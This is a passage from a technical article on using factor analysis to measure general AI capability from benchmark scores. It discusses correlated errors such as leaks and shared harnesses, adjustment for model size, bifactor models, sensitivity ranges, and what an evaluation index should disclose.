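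Identifying which two scores have correlated errors doesn't establish why the errors correlate. *Measuring change in mathematics enjoyment* examined a fourth-grade questionnaire with seven positively worded statements and two negatively worded ones. The paper compared a one-factor model with a version in which the errors of the two negative statements could correlate. It notes that such a correlation could come from the negative wording, the boredom that the two statements describe, or both. Similarly, a residual correlation between two programming benchmarks could come from leaked answers or from a real skill that only those two require.

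Tetrads and residuals cannot reveal an error that the factor fully absorbs, such as a boost from general practice that raises every score in proportion to its loading.

### Adjusting for model size

If an evaluator suspects a particular common cause and can measure it, a more direct approach is to predict each benchmark's scores from that cause, subtract the predictions, and analyse what remains.

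Kearns did this for model size, using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and evaluating logical formulas. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-curve that predicted the score from the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a minimum equal to the score from random guessing. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in a subtask's scores. Removing its effect lowered the mean correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first principal component's share of the variance from 62% to 49%.

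Model size therefore explains part of the correlation between subtasks. Most of the correlation could still come from abilities that vary between models of equal size, or from shared errors. All 19 subtasks were multiple-choice and ran through the same harness, so a model that handled the format badly would probably lose marks on many of them.

Kearns thinks the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. To test this, he fitted four five-factor models to raw or transformed scores, with or without size as an influence on the factors. The transformation resembles the logit but also allows for guessing.

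| Scores | Size included | First factor's share of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% |
| Transformed | No | 41% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% |

Kearns doesn't report the share for the fourth model, which used raw scores and included size. The table suggests that the dominant factor shrank because of the transformation, since adding size afterwards didn't change its share. The correlation between the factor and size is still informative, but the drop from 72% to 41% is not evidence that size produced the factor.

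The full model, with size and transformed scores, also had a lower mean squared error than principal components when predicting held-out subtasks (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

### Why adjustment also removes progress

Larger AI models are usually more capable, so adjusting for size removes real capability along with any error related to size. Suppose size explains 40% of the variance in capability. If A and B have independent errors, the adjustment lowers their correlation from 0.72 to 0.61, although there was no shared error to remove. If they instead share the leak, with covariance 0.10, and the leak is unrelated to size, the adjustment lowers their correlation from 0.82 to 0.75 but removes none of the leak.

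The same applies to release dates, since newer models also benefit from real progress. If the correlations fall after adjustment, the benchmarks share a trend, but it's still unclear how much of that trend is error. Adjustment is more useful for comparing models of similar size or age, because the general advantage of larger or newer models is then irrelevant.

### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

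Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, from August 2026, adds a prediction test to the date adjustment described earlier. It examines whether benchmarks of professional and agentic work measure anything that a general capability score misses. The data come from a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one firm runs every benchmark through a single harness. Zhu classifies four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations (each one AI model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve.

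Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds only about an hour before collecting the data. The evidence for this is file timestamps rather than a public registration.

| Hypothesis | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor has more than 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in the first factor | About 50% | Yes |
| Date adjustment lowers the first factor's share by at least 15 points | From 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7) | No |
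| After adjustment, the economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps only one factor | No |
| Several factors predict held-out economic scores better than one index | Mean squared error lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

The drop after date adjustment has a wide interval and depends on which rows Zhu uses. With one row for each of 89 AI models, the drop is 24.1 points, well above the threshold. The share also depends on the number of factors. It comes from a model with three factors, although no rule for choosing the number of factors selected three. With one factor, the share would be 100% by definition.

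When Zhu fitted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But two non-economic benchmarks also had high loadings on that factor, Terminal-Bench Hard at 0.82 and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, at 0.69. Two of the correlations between the three factors were also high, at 0.67 and 0.72. Zhu rightly treats this grouping as exploratory.

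For the prediction test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either the mean of those eleven scores or three factor scores. Zhu divided the configurations into five groups and estimated the factors without the group being predicted, so that no held-out score could influence its own prediction. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients, the mean explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors clearly improved predictions for GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ³-Banking, but the interval for the improvement on τ²-Bench included zero.

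The result reversed with methods based on decision trees. Using three factors instead of the mean raised the mean squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu notes that both methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression even from the mean alone, and that they handled three inputs poorly with only 96 configurations. This explanation is reasonable, but the plan had not specified a prediction method, so the advantage of several factors should be read as a finding about linear prediction.

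### Why structure and prediction can disagree

Parallel analysis is a much stricter test for a second factor than prediction is. As in Ilić and Gignac's data, the first eigenvalue is so large (9.53 out of a total of 12) that little is left for the second, which is 0.91 and would have to exceed 1.57 to pass. To pass the prediction test, a second dimension only has to reduce the error slightly but consistently, and 96 configurations are enough to detect that.

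The prediction test also used a weak one-dimensional baseline, the mean score. The mean gives every benchmark equal weight, so some of the three-factor model's improvement over it may come from better weights rather than additional abilities. Zhu also tried the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance in the held-out scores. That is surprisingly little for a factor that accounts for most of the common variance, and Zhu reports that the data determine its direction only weakly. A better estimate of a single factor might have come closer to the three-factor result.

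Three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, reducing mean squared error by an average of 0.048 across all eight. Zhu concludes that the leaderboard contains structure that one index misses, and that the economic benchmarks share this structure without forming a separate factor.

Some of that structure could be shared error. Two of the twelve benchmarks belong to the Terminal-Bench family and two to the τ-Bench family, which uses simulated customers. When Zhu withheld one member of a family, the other remained among the predictors. If some models happen to suit the way the simulated customers behave, their τ²-Bench scores would help predict their τ³-Banking scores even if the two tests required no special ability in common. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test. That would remove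 the link within the τ-Bench family, but Terminal-Bench Hard would still be among the predictors of Terminal-Bench v2.1, and all twelve benchmarks would still share a harness. Predicting performance on real professional tasks, with a different harness and independent graders, would be better evidence that the extra factors represent abilities.

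## Correcting for shared errors and reporting what remains uncertain

An evaluator who expects benchmarks to share an error can include that error in the model, merge the affected benchmarks, or look for new indicators that don't have it. Each correction rests on an assumption that the evaluator can't fully test using the scores. If none of these assumptions is credible, the evaluator can still report how much the results change with the assumed size of the error.

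### Error covariances and method factors

The smallest correction allows the errors of one specified pair of scores to correlate. In the running example, a fit with a free error covariance for A and B recovers the true loadings and reduces the factor score's mean squared error from 0.157 to 0.140. The evaluator has to assume that the other five pairs of errors are independent. The correction also makes the estimate of A's loading less precise, because it must now come from A's correlations with C and D, which are weaker than A's correlation with B. If the evaluator estimates A's squared loading from the correlations among A, C and D for 100 AI models, the standard error is about 0.13.

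When one cause affects a larger group, such as six tests that run through the same harness, a method factor is more economical. It adds one term for the shared error to each test's equation:

score_i = intercept_i + loading_i × capability + method loading_i × method factor + error_i

With the method factor's variance set to 1, the harness adds the product of two tests' method loadings to their covariance, so loadings of 0.4 and 0.3 add 0.12. Six tests form 15 pairs, so estimating a separate covariance for each pair would add 15 unknowns, while the method factor adds only six. However, the method factor assumes that a single cause produces all 15 covariances. That assumption would fail if the harness hurt some AI models by cutting off their history and others through an awkward prompt.

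The usual model also assumes that the method factor is uncorrelated with capability. That may be false, since a developer with a strong model may also have more staff to adapt it to a popular harness. The general factor would then include part of the harness error.

A bifactor model has one general factor and a further factor for each group of tests. *Identifiability of Bifactor Models* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact conditions under which the data determine such a model, assuming that every test belongs to one group and all the factors are uncorrelated. Each group needs at least three tests with non-zero loadings on the group's own factor, called method loadings. Three such groups are enough if each contains a test that also measures the general factor. With only two groups, one of them must also split into two parts, each with general and method loadings that aren't proportional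 to each other. This split requires at least four tests, and four are usually enough, so groups of four and three generally work but two groups of three do not.

Two benchmarks have only one covariance between them, which isn't enough to estimate a separate method loading for each. The evaluator can set the two loadings equal, which is equivalent to adding a single error covariance. For A and B, each loading would be √0.10, or about 0.32.

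Even an identified bifactor model can be hard to interpret. *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* discusses studies of mental disorders in which a group factor "collapses", meaning that its variance or most of its loadings come out close to zero. The general factor then represents whatever the tests in that group measure. For example, if an evaluator fits method factors for quizzes, mathematics tests and agentic tests, and the agentic one collapses, the general factor represents agentic ability and the other two factors describe how quizzes and mathematics tests differ from it. To fix the general factor's meaning in advance, an evaluator can choose one reference group and give it no method factor.

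### How flexible models fit noise

Extra factors and covariances also help a model fit meaningless patterns. Falk and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Parsimony in Model Selection*, measured this by fitting several models to 10,000 random tables of positive correlations. The models came from research on a ten-item self-esteem questionnaire with five positive and five negative statements. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 0 for a model that does no better than treating all the items as uncorrelated, and 1 for a perfect fit.

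On real answers from 1,127 people, a single-factor model had a CFI of 0.78. A model that also let the errors of similarly worded statements correlate reached 0.99. But this second model averaged about 0.79 on the random tables, so it fitted meaningless data roughly as well as the single factor fitted the real answers. CFI's correction for the number of parameters was clearly too small here. The second model's flexibility alone doesn't explain its CFI of 0.99, but it makes the gap between the two models a poor measure of the evidence for shared errors.

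Bifactor models also tended to fit random tables better than a single-factor model on the Tucker–Lewis index, which has a stronger correction. A bifactor model with correlated method factors scored at least 0.5 on about half of the tables, compared with 8% for a single factor. Almost none of the fits, however, reached the level researchers usually accept.

*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* compared the bifactor model of human abilities with one in which general ability affects tests only through narrower abilities. The bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and its comparative fit index (CFI) was higher by an average of 0.085. This consistent advantage could mean that the bifactor model is right, or that it fits any data more easily.

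### A general factor and six benchmark factors

The largest application to AI models is *AI Cartography* (Hardy et al.), which analysed 4,287 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with about 88 million answers to individual questions. The leaderboard ran all six of its benchmarks through one harness. The paper divided the variance of the benchmark scores among four characteristics and their combinations.

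| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor who submitted the model | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment (such as chat tuning, merging or compression) | 2% |
| Combinations of two or three of these | 27% |
| Everything else | 15% |

The benchmark's 43% share mostly reflects differences in difficulty, which don't affect rankings. The largest combination of two characteristics is benchmark with deployment, at 5%, so the same kind of tuning helps more on some benchmarks than on others. The exact shares depend on the statistical model and the grouping. In simpler models without combinations, contributors accounted for 14–16% and architecture for 9–11%, depending on how finely Hardy and colleagues grouped them. Contributors had the larger share every time. The labels come from leaderboard records of unknown quality, so the shares describe associations and don't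 show what causes a high score.

Before dividing the variance, Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures on repeated random samples of questions. To see how much of the models' fit came from their flexibility, they also refitted them after shuffling the questions among the benchmarks. The comparative fit index (CFI) for the single-factor model doesn't change, because that model doesn't depend on which benchmark a question belongs to.

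| Structure | CFI, true benchmarks | CFI, shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| General factor and six independent benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| General factor and six correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The bifactor model keeps nearly half of its advantage in fit over a single-factor model when the questions are shuffled across benchmarks. When its benchmark factors are allowed to correlate, it fits the shuffled questions better than the ordinary bifactor model fits the questions in their true benchmarks. Real links between questions in different benchmarks may explain some of this, but it is a strong reason not to choose a model structure by fit alone.

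The models ranked differently when tested on predicting withheld answers. Hardy and colleagues measured how often each model assigned a higher chance of success to a right answer than to a wrong one. The ordinary bifactor model scored 95%, a single factor 90%, and the bifactor model with correlated benchmark factors only 77%. This last model is the most flexible, and its score is so low that difficulty in estimating it may have contributed. A model with six uncorrelated benchmark factors and no general factor also scored 95%, so this test doesn't establish that a general factor exists. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model for its balance of fit, prediction and simplicity.

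The reliability of its benchmark-specific abilities, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for the instruction-following test IFEval and 0.62 for the hardest MATH problems, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, by 0.52. It changed the other five specific abilities by 0.13 or less in either direction. On IFEval, size therefore seems to help mainly by raising the general factor, and the ability specific to the test depends on tuning.

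Rankings by the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there. Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that the top positions are sensitive to noise. Noise is probably part of the explanation, but the general factor also leaves out real benchmark-specific skills, such as following instructions well.

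This study doesn't solve the problem in the running example, because a factor for each benchmark captures what that benchmark's questions have in common, and the leak affects both A and B. All six benchmarks used one harness, so a harness error that affected all of them would go mostly into the general factor. Hardy and colleagues also report that every structure they tried underestimated the links between questions in different benchmarks.

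### Merging benchmarks with a common source

A simpler correction is to average the scores from benchmarks that share a source and use the result as one indicator, called a composite. If the evaluator averages A and B, their shared error becomes part of the composite's error. The errors in the composite, C, and D are then independent, so the ordinary one-factor model is correct.

Correcting for the shared error doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Using a plain average of A and B gives the factor score a mean squared error of 0.157, the same as the fit that ignores the shared error. The average gives B as much weight as A although B has a larger error, so dropping B would reduce the mean squared error to 0.147, and giving A twice B's weight would reduce it to 0.143. The plain average does fix the overconfidence, since the model now implies an error variance of 0.157 instead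 of 0.065.

Merging also discards information. With A and B separate and their error covariance free, the evaluator could test one condition on the correlations, but the three indicators left after merging allow no such test. An AI model with a score on only one of the two benchmarks has no composite score, which is a serious drawback in a table as sparse as Epoch's. The evaluator also can no longer see when an AI model did unusually well on A compared with B, which might be a sign of a leak.

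Merging tests that share a source of error can leave the factor loadings unidentified. In the hypothetical suite of five tests, one common source links the two quizzes, and a shared grader and a shared harness link the other three tests. Merging the linked tests leaves two composites, one for the quizzes and one for the other three tests, and two indicators are too few to identify the loadings. Adding three error covariances to the model instead would have kept the loadings identified. Merging works best for near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same benchmark.

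### Finding indicators with independent errors

New indicators can replace assumptions with data, much as unemployment figures from a separate survey helped distinguish growth from the errors in two estimates of US output. In AI evaluation, the best candidates are tests that models can't have seen, repeat runs under different conditions, and trials in real work, though none is free of every shared error.

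In March 2025, MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, gave AI models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest. The organisers had kept the problems secret, so models trained earlier could not have memorised the answers, and human judges marked the proofs. This avoids errors from leaked questions and from the biases of an AI grader. But developers train heavily on competition mathematics, so the test could still share an error with other mathematics benchmarks. None of the models in the first round of results averaged above 5%, and scores that close to zero reveal little about differences in capability. The protection against leaks is also temporary, because later models may have trained on the published problems. An evaluator who wants to track capability over time has to keep a set of questions private, or keep writing new ones and link each new set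 to the old scale.

Repeating a benchmark with another operator and harness addresses a different error, the one introduced by how the benchmark is run. For example, OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026 with two harness settings changed. The rerun doesn't correct for leaked games, which would help the model in both runs. OpenAI also had an interest in the higher score, so an outside operator would be better.

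Two runs of one benchmark shouldn't count as two independent indicators, since they use the same questions. They are more useful for measuring the error that comes from the harness. Suppose an evaluator runs many AI models on benchmarks A and B under two harnesses, and subtracts each model's second score from its first on each benchmark. Capability, leaks and the choice of questions cancel out, provided they affect both runs equally. If the two harnesses' errors are unrelated, the covariance between the differences on A and the differences on B is the sum of two error covariances between A and B, one from each harness. An evaluator could use this estimate in the factor model instead of guessing how much error the benchmarks share through the harness.

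Field trials are the least like benchmarks. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A leaked answer key or a biased AI grader could not have affected this result. However, the projects were public, so the AI models had probably trained on some of their code, as they may have for programming benchmarks that draw on public projects. The result also depends on the editing software and on how well people used it. The most important limitation for factor analysis is that one trial covers only the tools available at the time, while a column in the score table needs results for dozens of AI models. Field trials are therefore more practical as an outside check on the factor than as an indicator.

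Even that check can fail if the evaluator uses a bifactor model. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* explains that the model isn't identified when all the tests have the same loadings and both the general and specific factors may be related to the outcome. Suppose every benchmark in three groups has a loading of 0.8 on capability and 0.3 on its group's method factor, and correlates at 0.40 with success in a field trial. Capability could correlate with success at 0.5 and the method factors not at all, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Capability could also correlate at only 0.35 and each method factor at 0.4, since 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.40. The evaluator could identify the model by assuming that one group's method factor is unrelated to the outcome.

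### Reporting a range

Suppose the evaluator has only A, B and C, and no new indicator is available. The observed correlation of A and B is 0.82, and some unknown part of it is shared error. For any assumed error covariance, the three-benchmark formula becomes

loading_A² = (0.82 − error covariance) × 0.63 / 0.56

The evaluator can repeat the whole analysis for several values. The last two columns are for the AI model that scored 1.5 on A, 0.5 on B and 1.0 on C.

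| Assumed error covariance | Squared loading of A | Factor score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.4 to 2.1 |

All four rows reproduce the observed correlations exactly. This AI model's factor score hardly changes across them, but its interval is about 75% wider in the last row than in the first. Other comparisons depend more on the assumed error covariance. Suppose model X scores 1 on both A and B and 0 on C, while model Y scores 0.7 on A and B and 1 on C. X leads by 0.21 if the errors are independent, but Y leads by 0.07 if their covariance is 0.15. The index should therefore report the order of X and Y as undetermined.

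A standard error does not include this uncertainty, because it measures how much the estimate would vary between samples of AI models if the fitted model were correct. With 1,000 AI models and an assumed covariance of zero, the standard error of A's squared loading is about 0.024. This gives a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.97, well above the true value of 0.81. Adding more AI models would narrow the interval around the wrong value but would not change the gap between 0.75 and 0.92.

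The evaluator could report that A's squared loading is between 0.75 and 0.92 if the errors of A and B have a covariance between 0 and 0.15 and are both independent of C's error. Adding the sampling error for 1,000 AI models at each end widens the range to between 0.71 and 0.97.

The limits on the error covariance need a justification, because the scores alone would allow any value from about −0.06 to 0.47, and so any squared loading from 0.40 to 0.99. The formula for a leak helps by converting a limit into a score gain, whose plausibility people can debate. If half of the AI models saw the leaked pages, a covariance of 0.15 means that those models gained about 0.77 standard deviations on each benchmark, or nearly 12 points if scores have a standard deviation of 15. An evaluator who thinks larger gains are plausible should extend the table to larger covariances. The table should also include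 negative values if the shared cause could push the two errors in opposite directions.

A Bayesian evaluator might instead put a prior on the error covariance and publish one wider interval. A single interval is convenient for readers, but the scores do little to narrow the prior beyond ruling out impossible values. The interval will therefore mostly reflect the prior, so the table should appear beside it.

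When several pairs are suspect, the evaluator should vary their covariances together and report the lowest and highest results, because varying one at a time can miss combinations that matter. The same approach works for other quantities that the data don't determine. For example, Aruoba and colleagues tried variance ratios from 0.65 to 1.15 for US output. If the estimated capability trend is 1.5 units a year and the evaluator thinks shared error grows by between 0 and 0.5 units a year, the evaluator should report progress of 1.0 to 1.5 units a year.

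### What an index should disclose

Other people can only repeat such an analysis if the index publishes what went into it.

| What to publish | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| Every score, with its source, date, harness, effort setting and number of runs | Whether results reported by developers, or a mixture of harnesses, drive the estimates |
| The number of AI models with scores on each pair of benchmarks | Which correlations rest on enough data |
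| The suspect pairs and their suspected causes, listed before the fit | Whether the evaluator added error covariances only to improve the fit |
| The measurement equation, scale conventions and code | Whether another reasonable choice changes the result |
| Residual correlations and the alternative models tried | Whether errors treated as independent still move together |
| Results across the plausible error covariances | Which rankings and trends depend on the assumption |
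| Earlier versions of the index | Whether a revision came from new scores or a new method |

The measurement equation can even change how many abilities there appear to be. When Kearns transformed his scores and included model size, he found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, instead of a single dominant one. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the structure is more settled than it is.

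Publishing the underlying numbers also makes ordinary mistakes easier to find. Hardy and colleagues corrected a transcription error that affected values of one fit measure in an earlier version of their paper.

Publishing a private test's questions would destroy its main advantage, but the index's maintainers can still disclose who wrote the questions, when, how many there are, and which developers have had access to them, including through earlier evaluations. An outside auditor who agrees not to release the questions could inspect them and rerun the test on a sample of AI models. Once the evaluator retires a set of questions, it can publish them in full so that others can check the old scores.
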